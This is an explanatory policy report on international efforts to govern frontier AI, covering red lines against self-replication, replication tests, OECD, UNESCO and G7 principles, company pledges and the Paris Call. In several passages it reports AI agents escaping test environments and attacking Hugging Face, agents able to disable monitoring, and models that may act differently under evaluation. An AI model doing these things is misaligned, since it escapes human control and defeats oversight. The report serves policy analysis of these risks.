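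A developer that tests its own model knows it best but has the most to lose from a bad result. An outside tester has less of a conflict of interest but needs unusual access, including a version of the model without its trained refusals, since the model may otherwise fail an ability test because it declines to try. A government institute or a licensed organisation could do the testing if the law required developers to provide that version.

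Last, the rule needs to set consequences for failing a test. A model that passes the behaviour test but fails the ability test might stay in use if its weights are locked down and its network access is restricted. A model that copies itself unprompted should not be released until the developer has found the cause and a tester has repeated the work. A regulator could also set an early-warning level below the limit, as the Shanghai AI Laboratory does with its "yellow lines".

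The finished rule might read: "No developer may use or release a model that, in any of 3,000 runs by a licensed tester, makes a working copy of itself in a place that no named person has approved." It needs to cover use as well as release because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during the company's own testing, when a release-only rule would not yet have applied. The new rule is weaker than the original because it allows models that could copy themselves but don't, and models that do so too rarely to be caught in 3,000 runs.

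### What published tests have found

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, published RepliBench, a set of tests for self-replication, in April 2025. Its researchers divided replication into four areas: obtaining resources, obtaining the model's weights, getting a copy running elsewhere and keeping it running. They wrote 86 tasks in 20 groups and tested five frontier models on them. The best, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 groups, and on 9 when the researchers counted only the hardest versions. The institute concluded that none of the models posed a credible threat of replicating themselves, though they were improving quickly.

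These scores give the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. A model that succeeds at a task 7% of the time has about a 52% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent tries (1 − 0.93^10). The measure is sensible when a single success would be dangerous, but a high score doesn't mean that the model usually succeeds.

The tasks also test parts of the process separately. If a model had a 50% chance of passing each of four stages and only one try at each, it would complete all four about 6% of the time. It would do better if it could retry failed stages and worse if failed attempts set off an alarm. RepliBench can't show which case is more realistic.

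In a December 2025 report, the institute put the best models' success rate on its replication tests at about 60%, up from about 5% in 2023. It had not seen any model try to replicate spontaneously, and it thought an attempt was unlikely to succeed in real conditions. Both sets of results come from simplified environments and from models older than those released in 2026, so they are poor evidence that today's models have not crossed the Beijing line. They do show that the line is at least partly measurable and that models were approaching it fast.

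### Objections and replies

The Beijing lines repeatedly use words such as "unduly", "substantially" and "serious", and critics can reasonably ask who decides what they mean. The OECD.AI post acknowledges that power seeking is hard to define, and asks whether it would include a persuasive answer or an agent seeking more computing power for a harmless task. It suggests forbidding actions that leave the system with "a substantially greater capability to achieve goals in future", but installing a useful program or taking good notes arguably does this too. The post's fallback, a list of special cases, seems more promising, although anything missing from the list would be allowed.

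Testing is a more fundamental problem. Participants at the London meeting worried that a model might behave well under evaluation and pursue different goals elsewhere, so monitoring could miss a breach of even a perfectly worded red line. In response, proponents suggest a form of approval before release, in which the developer would have to show with high confidence that no violation will occur.

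The OECD.AI post says of whether developers of current large language models could meet such a standard that "probably they cannot", because nobody understands the models' workings well enough. If regulators applied the rule as written, they would have to keep today's leading models off the market until someone invented a more predictable kind of AI. The post accepts this, arguing that the level of safety should depend on what people need protection from, not on what companies can manage. Governments that want these models for their economies and armed forces are unlikely to agree, and if they lower the standard to one that companies can meet, the problem of hidden behaviour returns.

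States may also refuse inspection. The London participants expected governments and companies to claim national security exemptions by arguing that everyone benefits if their side wins the AI race. The Global Call's organisers reply that rivals have signed arms treaties before. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, international inspectors have overseen the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared weapons.

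But another of their examples, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1975, has no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union ran a vast secret weapons programme after ratifying it. Together, the precedents suggest that rival states will sign a ban, but that their signatures may mean little without inspection.

The organisers also cite the Mine Ban Treaty, which smaller countries concluded without the largest military powers. This precedent is weaker for AI, since countries without frontier developers have little to give up. Their leverage is as customers, and the Beijing scientists hoped to use market access in this way. Most of the London participants preferred not to wait for a treaty and favoured putting red lines into government purchasing, finance and existing regulation country by country. For weapons, several wanted courts to apply the existing conventions to AI, since a new treaty might be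 weaker.

Some objectors think the red lines come too late. Participants in London noted that companies already use AI to train and improve other AI, so any limit on self-improvement would be arbitrary. The Beijing wording partly avoids this problem because it allows systems to improve with human approval and assistance, which they have when engineers direct the work. However, it doesn't specify how much assistance is enough.

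The red line on cyberattacks may already have been crossed. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without instructions to do so, and whether they crossed the line depends only on whether the harm was "serious". In 2024 the scientists had asked for working tests before there was any meaningful risk of a crossing. Proponents see the incident as a reason to hurry, and it has brought governments into the discussion.

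### Where the talks stood in December 2026

By early December 2026, governments had neither reached the agreement that the Global Call demanded nor opened negotiations on a treaty of red lines.

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts to assess evidence on AI, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting where governments and others exchange views. Neither can bind a country. The campaign had suggested that the panel publish a brief on where scientists agree about verifiable red lines. It also wanted the Dialogue to lead a consultation to define a set of red lines, with an outcome document summarising them at the Geneva session in July 2026. In November the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, was still asking member states to develop a framework within a year for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's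 *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Even if states did as he asked, the framework could arrive almost a year after the campaign's deadline.

The closest thing to a government endorsement came on 21 September, when the president of Finland and the prime minister of Norway launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) lists the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia and South Africa among the call's 22 signatories. They want mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation, and they ask UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when AI systems cross defined capability thresholds. InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026) reports that the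 text mentions the Hugging Face attack but deliberately does not ask for a pause in development. The call is not binding and sets no thresholds. The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign it.

The American position is the largest obstacle to a UN treaty. President Trump told the General Assembly the next day that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, as quoted in Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). China, by contrast, wants the UN to be the main channel for governing AI, its foreign ministry said in Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). The United States would therefore have to accept the UN as the forum before countries could discuss the treaty's content.

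The two countries have made more progress with each other. They held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, as part of their trade talks. At the end of that month they agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and to meet again in November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that the White House called the dialogue a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", after Trump's preferred term for AI, while the Chinese government called it an "AI Dialogue".

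Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, the lead American negotiator, said in November that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that both governments had confirmed the next session for 27 November.

A channel for incidents lets one government warn the other after something has gone wrong, but it forbids nothing and doesn't require either side to let the other inspect its laboratories. Shared testing methods would be more useful for red lines, since two countries can't agree on a pass mark if they measure different things. The Standard's *Trump says he and China's Xi want moderate AI rules* reports that Trump, after meeting President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November, said the two would work together on reasonable AI rules. Bessent added that the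 leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this.

One binding international treaty on AI exists, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention, which opened for signature in September 2024. It requires its parties to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but it does not prohibit self-replication or any of the other four items on the Beijing list.

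## Principles adopted by groups of governments

The texts on AI that governments have adopted together have no legal force yet, because the Council of Europe's convention has not taken effect. The main ones besides the convention are the OECD's AI Principles, UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI and the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct for developers. Their values overlap heavily, but the follow-up differs. The OECD reviews governments' progress, UNESCO helps countries assess themselves, and companies can publish reports on how they follow the G7 code.

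### The OECD Principles

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is a group of 38 mostly wealthy democracies that coordinates economic policy. It adopted its AI Principles in May 2019, the first standard on AI agreed between governments, and revised them in May 2024. The OECD's *Evolving with innovation* counts 47 jurisdictions that endorse them, including the European Union. The five values-based principles are, in substance:

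1. AI should contribute to inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being.
2. It should respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy.
3. People should know when they are dealing with AI, and those it harms should be able to challenge its output.
4. AI systems should be robust, secure and safe.
5. The people and organisations behind a system should be accountable for it.

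Five further recommendations tell governments what to do, such as investing in research and preparing workers for change.

The fourth principle comes closest to a restraint. Since the 2024 revision, it has called for mechanisms, "as appropriate", that let people override, repair or safely shut down a system that risks causing undue harm. It doesn't specify who decides when a mechanism is appropriate.

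The OECD adopted its AI principles as a recommendation, which, unlike an OECD decision, does not bind its members. *OECD updates AI principles* (2024), by the law firm Cuatrecasas, says the recommendation represents a political commitment. The OECD (2024) reported to ministers on how governments had implemented it, but has no power to penalise a government that ignores it.

The OECD has had a clearer effect on legal definitions. In November 2023 it revised its definition of an AI system, which is now a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions, content or decisions. The EU AI Act and the Council of Europe convention use almost the same words, and California's SB 53 uses a close variant. The word "infers" helps separate AI from software that only follows rules a programmer wrote. A common definition helps companies that sell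 in several countries and regulators who want to exchange information. But it determines only what a law covers, and legislators can adopt it without adopting any of the five principles.

### UNESCO's Recommendation and its readiness assessments

UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, has many more members than the OECD. Its 193 member states adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021. It includes an unusually plain prohibition: "AI systems should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes." It also advises against ceding life-and-death decisions to AI.

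A critic could compare a particular government programme with this sentence, which is hard to do with most of the Asilomar or Dumfries House principles. However, "should" makes it advice, and the Recommendation defines neither social scoring nor mass surveillance, so a government can describe a city-wide network of face-recognition cameras as crime prevention. China, which runs one of the world's largest state surveillance systems, adopted the text with the other members. The United States was not a member of UNESCO at the time. It rejoined in 2023, then announced in 2025 that it would leave again at the end of 2026.

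UNESCO's main follow-up tool is its Readiness Assessment Methodology, a long questionnaire that a country completes with UNESCO's support. The questions cover the country's laws, society, economy, education and research, and technical infrastructure. The result is usually a public report with recommendations. An assessment might find gaps that a government can act on, such as the lack of a data protection authority or a shortage of officials who understand AI. Governments must agree to take part, and the assessment measures whether a country is prepared to govern AI, not whether its police have stopped mass surveillance.

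### What the G7 asks of companies

The Group of Seven (G7), made up of the United States, Japan, Germany, Britain, France, Italy and Canada, addressed developers directly. Talks that began at its 2023 summit in Hiroshima produced a voluntary code of conduct that October, with 11 actions for organisations developing advanced AI. They should:

1. find and reduce risks throughout development
2. watch for misuse and faults after release
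3. publish what their systems can and cannot do
4. share information about incidents
5. publish their policies for managing risk
6. protect models against theft and intrusion
7. help people identify AI-generated content
8. put priority on safety research
9. work on global problems such as climate and health
10. support technical standards
11. protect personal data and intellectual property

Most of these are duties to follow a process. Under the first action, developers should assess and mitigate several risks that also appear in the Beijing statement, including weapons, cyberattacks and models that copy themselves. The code sets no limit that a model must not cross, though it does contain a general prohibition on developing or deploying systems in ways that pose "substantial risks" to safety, security and human rights. The developer decides what counts as substantial.

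The G7 then asked the OECD to find a way to monitor the code, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). In response, the OECD launched a questionnaire in February 2025, with 39 questions that any eligible organisation may answer and publish. A second version followed in May 2026, with more tick boxes and separate guidance for model developers, application developers and organisations that only use AI.

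By 19 November 2026 the OECD had published 25 reports from 2025 and 35 from 2026. Participants range from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft to Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea, all of which reported in both years. The OECD had published none from Meta or xAI. In May the OECD (2026) announced that more than 50 organisations had pledged to use the new version, including Mistral AI, France's leading developer, but Mistral had not filed by 19 November. Companies based in China can't take part because eligibility depends on their country's links with the OECD.

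The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* calls for a report at least every 12 months. At least nine of the organisations that reported in 2025, including Amazon and SoftBank, had missed that interval by 19 November.

Under the same document, OECD staff check only that an organisation is eligible, has answered every question and has provided working links. They do not assess whether the answers are true. The OECD may remove an organisation from its public listing for giving inaccurate information or acting inconsistently with its report, but because staff do not look for either problem, someone else would have to find it.

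### From a principle to an answer

The first action in the G7 code makes the OECD principle that AI should be secure and safe more concrete by calling for testing in secure environments. The OECD then uses a questionnaire to ask companies whether, when and how they test in such environments. In its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), for example, OpenAI answered that it does so for unreleased models, sensitive data and some exercises in which testers attack the system. It said it limits access to approved users, keeps audit logs and monitors the environments for security.

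The escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 doesn't prove that the company's answer was false when given 15 months earlier, since OpenAI may have changed its set-up. The answer was also mainly about keeping unapproved people out, and the question hadn't asked how OpenAI would keep a model in. The 2026 questionnaire, the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*, covers this better, with boxes for network isolation and for restrictions on outgoing internet access. A ticked box still shows only that the company claims to have the measure, not that the measure would stop a capable agent.

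Other answers in OpenAI's report are easier to check, though not always in the way that matters:

| OpenAI's answer in April 2025 | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|
| The independent testers METR and Apollo examined its o1 model | Both organisations can confirm or dispute it, and OpenAI's report on the model is public |
| More than 100 outside testers, speaking 45 languages, tried GPT-4o before launch | OpenAI's own report on GPT-4o should match, but only the company has the full records |
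| A model with "High" capability needs sufficient safeguards before deployment | The policy is public, but OpenAI judges what is sufficient |
| Testing environments restrict access and keep logs | Almost nothing, unless a failure becomes public |

Anthropic, by contrast, did little more than refer readers to pages on its own website in 33 of the 39 answers in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025). This avoids duplication, and the pages may well contain more detail than a questionnaire would, but the company can change them at any time. *Voluntary Commitments*, the page that many of those answers link to, now describes how Anthropic complies with SB 53, which became law five months after the report. Readers who follow the link today therefore see a later text, and would need an archived copy to find out what Anthropic had told the OECD in April 2025.

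### What studies of the reports found

For *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) read the first 24 reports, surveyed 110 people working on AI and interviewed some of those involved. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten combined these with details of particular models, and one concentrated on its models. A customer comparing two developers could easily find that one report describes company policy and the other describes particular models.

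Most answers were high-level and hard to verify. Organisations described their testing programmes but seldom gave error rates or test scores, and most did not clearly separate what they were already doing from what they planned to do. The answers were vague partly because many questions asked whether an organisation did something, which encouraged it to say yes and describe a policy. Bogen and colleagues noted that companies under intense public scrutiny, which could have given the most detailed answers, may give less detail and direct readers to documents they manage themselves.

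The OECD (2025) was more favourable in its own analysis of 20 of the reports, concluding that larger technology firms tend to have more advanced practices, particularly for assessing society-wide risks. Because the analysis relied on what the firms wrote about themselves, some of that difference could come from large firms having more staff to write reports. Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’?*, noted that the reports varied widely and that companies often cited EU legislation as an influence on their governance. Some of the practices credited to the voluntary code may therefore be partly a result of binding law.

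The second version should make answers easier to compare. It also asks developers how they define when a severe risk becomes "unreasonable". The answers could reveal that a company has no capability thresholds, although a company without formal thresholds may describe its decision process instead. Bogen and colleagues had recommended that reports state which parts an independent auditor had reviewed, when, and with what findings. That would help more than extra tick boxes because readers would know which claims someone had tested.

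### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU. Countries outside Europe may also join its AI convention, and the United States, Canada and Japan have signed. A state that ratifies the convention must ensure that public bodies' use of AI is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It must provide remedies for people whose rights an AI system has violated, require risk assessments, and set up or designate an oversight body. It must also consider whether to ban uses it regards as incompatible with those values. The convention itself bans no uses, so two parties could reach opposite conclusions about the same system and both comply.

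The duties are weaker for private companies, except when they act on behalf of a public authority, in which case the state must apply the convention's main rules in full. For all other companies, each state declares whether it will apply those rules or take "other appropriate measures" to address the risks. The Dutch government's treaty database lists the declarations on its page *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. Norway chose to apply the rules, while Ukraine chose other measures. The EU will apply the rules through the AI Act, which suggests that the convention will add few duties for companies in Europe.

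The convention does not cover national defence. States may also exclude activities that protect national security, though these must still respect international human rights law. Research on systems not yet available for use is exempt too, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. It is unclear whether that exception would cover an escape like the one in July.

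Parties to the convention will have to report to a conference of all the parties within two years of joining, and regularly after that. No international court or regulator can fine a state for breaching the convention.

The Council of Europe's AI convention has not yet taken effect. BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* explains that five signatories must ratify it, including at least three Council of Europe members, and that it takes effect on the first day of the month after a further three months have passed. By 23 October 2026 there were 21 signatories, but only the EU, which is not a Council of Europe member, had ratified. Even if four more had ratified the next day, the convention could not have entered into force before 1 February 2027.

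### Whether reporting changes conduct

One criticism of these arrangements is that a government can endorse a principle, ignore it and face no sanction. Defenders reply that reporting to peers has changed conduct in other fields without the threat of a fine.

Money laundering is probably their best example. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body, issues recommendations that are not legally binding. But experts from other countries visit each member and rate its laws and how well they work. The task force then publicly lists countries with serious gaps, and many governments have rewritten their laws to get off the list. Kida and Paetzold, economists at the International Monetary Fund, estimated in 2021 that listing reduces a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of its GDP.

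For companies, the closer comparison is the US Toxics Release Inventory, which has made factories publish their emissions of listed chemicals since the late 1980s. Reported emissions fell by almost half in the first decade or so, though part of that was due to other regulations and changes in how factories counted them.

Neither example transfers easily to AI. The task force has outside assessors and a list that investors act on. The factories had a legal duty to report, in units that anyone could compare. The Hiroshima reports have none of these features. When University of Tokyo researchers interviewed 11 of the reporting organisations, some objected to ranking or scoring the reports. Bogen and colleagues suggest that governments and large customers take good reports into account when buying AI, which would at least give companies a commercial reason to report well.

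Most of the evidence that reporting has changed anything in AI comes from the participants. The *Reporting Framework* from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications records that participants found internal benefits. According to Bogen and colleagues, preparing a report can help an organisation clarify who is responsible for what and notice gaps in its policies. This is plausible, and it could make a company safer even if nobody outside read the report. But neither Bogen and colleagues nor the OECD measured companies' conduct before and after reporting. Comparing participants with companies that stayed out wouldn't show whether reporting changed conduct either, because the companies that volunteer are probably the ones that already had policies to describe.

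## Pledges that companies sign with governments

Companies don't sign the G7 code of conduct, so a developer that ignores it hasn't broken a promise. But governments have also persuaded companies to sign specific commitments. The Biden White House collected the first set in 2023 and 2024, and more companies made commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026 and the Paris Call on 9 November 2026. None of these four pledges carries a penalty, but in the United States a company that breaks a public promise may also be breaking consumer law.

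### The White House commitments

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight promises to the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies, including Nvidia, IBM and Palantir, joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies said they intended to keep the promises until regulations covering the same issues took effect. President Trump later revoked Biden's executive order on AI, but the promises stayed in place.

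The July text applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. A company whose next model would still be weaker than GPT-4 could therefore say that its pledge did not cover that model. In September the White House changed the text to cover models more powerful than the company's own best model.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* turned the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each an excerpt from the original text. A company earned a point if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed it had done what the indicator described. The researchers ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis. Two of them independently scored every company on every indicator and agreed 76% of the time. The whole team discussed and settled the rest. Much of the disagreement came from the promises' vague wording.

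| What the companies promised | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Have insiders and outsiders attack models to find dangers (red-teaming) | 3 | 35% |
| Share information about risks with other companies and governments | 4 | 53% |
| Protect model weights from theft | 3 | 23% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Help people identify AI-generated audio and images | 4 | 92% |
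| Publish what models can and cannot do | 7 | 64% |
| Research risks to society | 4 | 55% |
| Apply AI to society's greatest challenges and teach people about it | 3 | 35% |

Across all 30 indicators, the average company scored 53%. OpenAI came top with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed less than six months before the cut-off. The average for protecting model weights is uncertain because the paper gives Palantir zero in one place and full marks in another. If Palantir's score is zero, the average falls to 17%.

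The 92% average score for identifying AI-generated content overstates how well companies kept this promise, because half of them made no models that produce audio or images and received full points anyway. The other half still averaged 84%, which is higher than the result for any other promise.

All 16 companies published what their models could do, which also helps sell the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, which they did through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. They were also the only two whose published red-teaming covered every risk named in the promise, including models that copy themselves.

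The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of the most capable models, averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%. The Forum's technical guidance on keeping such commitments may have helped its members. But all six also signed in July 2023, and Inflection was the only other company that did. The gap could therefore also be due to signing early or to being a large company. Some companies outside the Forum hardly develop models at all, so a promise to protect model weights made little sense for them.

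### What the scores cannot show

A company may have scored zero because it kept its work secret, since only one of the eight promises, the one on reporting, required companies to publish anything. Secrecy is sometimes reasonable, because details of how a company guards its model weights could help a thief. But each security indicator was met by at least one company, so the others could probably have disclosed more without much danger.

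A point is also weak evidence that a company kept its promise. The researchers gave credit for constructive steps that met a minimum standard, even if the company also acted against the promise. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it partners with child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

It is also unclear how much the promises changed what companies did. OpenAI had already hired outside experts to red-team GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023, and it promised the White House this kind of testing four months later. Neither the study nor the research on the Hiroshima reports measures what companies would have done anyway.

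The promises also did not cover every danger. None of the 30 indicators measures whether a company can keep an AI agent inside its test environment, so OpenAI's top score was not evidence that it could prevent an incident like the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face.

The White House set up no way to monitor the promises or tell the public how companies were keeping them. The study recommends that future pledges specify what counts as completion, fit each company's business, and require companies to report what they have done, for example after six months.

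### The Seoul commitments

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. Nine of them had already made promises to the White House. The other seven included xAI, Mistral AI, Samsung and China's Zhipu AI. The total later rose to 20, according to Longterm Wiki.

Each company promised to decide what level of severe risk would be intolerable and to publish its reasoning in a safety framework. The commitments describe a sequence of steps:

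1. Assess the risks of a model before release and, where appropriate, before and during training.
2. Set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company reduced it, and give concrete examples.
3. Explain which safeguards will keep the risk below those thresholds.
4. Continue developing or deploying the model only if the risk that remains is below them.

The companies commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard is good enough. This is the strongest promise in the four pledges because it covers development as well as release and could require a company to give up its next product.

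The Seoul commitments leave every judgement to the company, which is their weakness. Suppose a company decides that helping a novice make a nerve agent is intolerable, and tests show that its new model could do this. The company adds filters, judges that few people would get past them, and releases the model. It has followed the Seoul procedure even if an outsider would have judged the filters useless. The promise to stop takes effect only if the company concludes that its own safeguards have failed. The commitments call for input from "trusted actors", including governments, but only "as appropriate". Companies may also change their approach if they publicly explain why.

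The deadline was the part that outsiders could check. Companies were to publish their frameworks by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. EA Crux Project's *International AI Safety Summits*, a wiki page, lists published frameworks for ten of the original 16 companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. It lists none for IBM, Inflection, Mistral AI, Samsung, Zhipu AI or the Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre in Abu Dhabi.

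The wiki is not authoritative, but its list is consistent with *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The paper counts twelve developers with published policies, including Nvidia and the coding company Magic, which joined the commitments later. xAI met the deadline only with a draft, published on the summit's opening day. It promised a revised version within three months and took about six.

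Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks when the Seoul summit opened. The other nine companies on METR's list published theirs afterwards, and Meta, Microsoft and Amazon did so in the two weeks before the deadline. This is better evidence that a pledge can make companies act than anything in the White House study, although it shows only that they wrote a document. Some might have done so anyway because European regulation was approaching.

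Companies that missed the deadline faced no consequences. The Paris summit should have been the occasion to ask them why they missed it, but its programme included no follow-up on the Seoul promises, according to *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Meta and xAI signed the Accord on 29 September 2026. The one-page document is less detailed than the 2023 commitments. In it, the companies say they "believe each company should implement" four layers of controls and audits. According to the Associated Press, the document covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of the company's board.

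The words "believe" and "should" matter because a company that never hires an auditor can still truthfully say it believes companies should have one. The sentence "Each company will hire an external auditor" would be false if any company failed to hire one.

The only firm commitment in the Accord is to hold meetings. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, the word "will" appears only at the end, where the companies promise that they "will meet regularly to establish standards and best practices".

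The article's author used to negotiate for the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments that reviews foreign purchases of American companies. If a purchase would threaten national security, CFIUS can let it proceed on conditions, such as keeping customers' data out of the buyer's reach. The law requires these agreements to be effective, verifiable, and monitorable and enforceable. The Accord does badly on all of these:

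- **Effective:** would the promised action reduce the danger? Controls and outside audits could, but much depends on what the auditor may see and whether a bad finding stops a release. The Accord leaves such details for later.
- **Verifiable:** could someone establish whether a company has complied? Nobody can check a belief.
- **Monitorable:** does someone have the job of looking? The White House has since set up an AI task force, but Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* describes it as aimed more at American leadership in the industry than at regulation.
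- **Enforceable:** does a breach cost anything? Trump called the Accord "morally binding", and nothing in it binds the companies legally.

In 2024 CFIUS announced that it had fined T-Mobile $60 million for breaking an agreement the company had made in order to merge with Sprint, another phone company. T-Mobile had failed to prevent unauthorised access to sensitive data and had failed to report some of that access promptly.

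A version of the Accord that met the CFIUS test might read: "By 1 March 2027, each company will hire a government-approved auditor, show it the records of every test in which a model left its intended environment, and publish the auditor's findings within 60 days." An official could check whether a company had done each of these things, but the Accord would still need a penalty for companies that had not.

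Better drafting alone wouldn't have produced such a text. Companies accept strict terms from CFIUS because the president can block their deal if they refuse. The White House had no comparable power over the release of an AI model, so the six companies had little reason to accept the word "will". The article also points out that under the Accord the companies still have a commercial incentive to keep testing more capable systems.

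The loose wording may have helped attract companies that avoid other schemes. Neither Meta nor xAI had published a report under the G7 code by mid-November, and neither signed the Paris Call.

### The Paris Call

President Emmanuel Macron of France convened about 50 political leaders, executives and researchers on 9 November 2026, many of them by video. In the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), which his office published, governments, researchers and developers commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. The framework is to build on existing efforts, and the Call acknowledges the Seoul commitments and the G7's Hiroshima process.

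ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) sets out the duties in more detail. Developers of advanced models will:

- tell the public about their systems' abilities, limits and known risks
- help qualified independent experts to evaluate them
- set up ways of shutting them down
- strengthen internal oversight

Governments plan to open confidential channels for whistleblowers to report systemic risks without fear of reprisal. They will also clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders. Clear liability could matter more than anything the developers promised, because it would let victims recover their losses in court. It would require new law in many countries.

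The signatories also agreed to publish non-sensitive evaluation results in a standard format and in one public collection. This would make them easier to compare than the Hiroshima reports. The evaluations are to focus on cyberattacks; nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical risks; and loss of control. The signatories promised better early warnings of serious incidents and will study whether to create a special mechanism for international cooperation on them.

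The promise to build shutdown mechanisms is the most concrete, but a company can easily meet its wording without being able to stop an advanced system. A switch that works on an ordinary program may not work on agents that can disable monitoring, as OpenAI said some of its own could. A stricter promise would require the company to show an outside tester that it can stop a system that resists shutdown.

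The Paris Call also has no shared risk limits, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Seoul signatories at least had to set their own thresholds. The French Center for AI Safety, which helps to run the Global Call for AI Red Lines, said the text lacked teeth. The Élysée's announcement gives no timetable or sanctions, according to Libnanews (2026). Without a deadline, a company that has done nothing can always say that it is still working on its pledges. The Seoul commitments had a deadline, which made it easy to count the companies that missed it.

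### Who signed in Paris and who only attended

Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call. The countries are France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. The companies are OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Hugging Face, Cohere, Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Research groups also backed it, including LawZero, the safety organisation founded by Yoshua Bengio.

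The leaders of Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone took part in the meeting, as did US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, but none of those four countries signed. Google, Meta and China didn't sign either. But Macron wrote afterwards that the meeting had secured commitments "from everyone", in the translation in NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026). dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP/KI-Risiken* notes that the list of participants included no official representative of the European Union, which has binding rules on much of the same subject.

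Only OpenAI and Anthropic signed both the Accord and the Paris Call. The Call remains open to new signatories, so the list may grow.

Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the Paris meeting that he would put AI at the forefront of the group's discussions. He also offered the expertise of the UK's AI Security Institute. In November he described the aim as advancing international standards, which is more modest than the agreement on absolute limits he hoped for when the Dumfries House Principles appeared in December.

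The G20 is an attractive forum for an AI agreement because the United States, China and the European Union all belong to it. But it works by consensus, and its declarations aren't binding. In 2019 its members endorsed AI principles drawn from those of the OECD, with no penalties attached. A G20 agreement in 2027 would therefore probably be another pledge unless governments turned it into national law.

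### When a broken promise is illegal

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) protects consumers and competition in the United States. The law that created it, the FTC Act, prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. A company that makes a voluntary promise can break this law by misleading people about whether it keeps that promise.

Under a policy the FTC adopted in 1983, a practice is deceptive if it meets three conditions:

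1. The company said something, or left something out, in a way that was likely to mislead.
2. A consumer acting reasonably would have been misled.
3. The point was material, meaning that it was likely to affect what people buy or do.

The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone or that a customer lost money.

Suppose a company released a major new model without any outside red-teaming while its website still listed the White House promise to have independent experts test such models. A customer could reasonably read this as a claim that outsiders had tested the new model. The company's best defence would probably be that the promise, as worded in July 2023, never covered models weaker than the best on the market.

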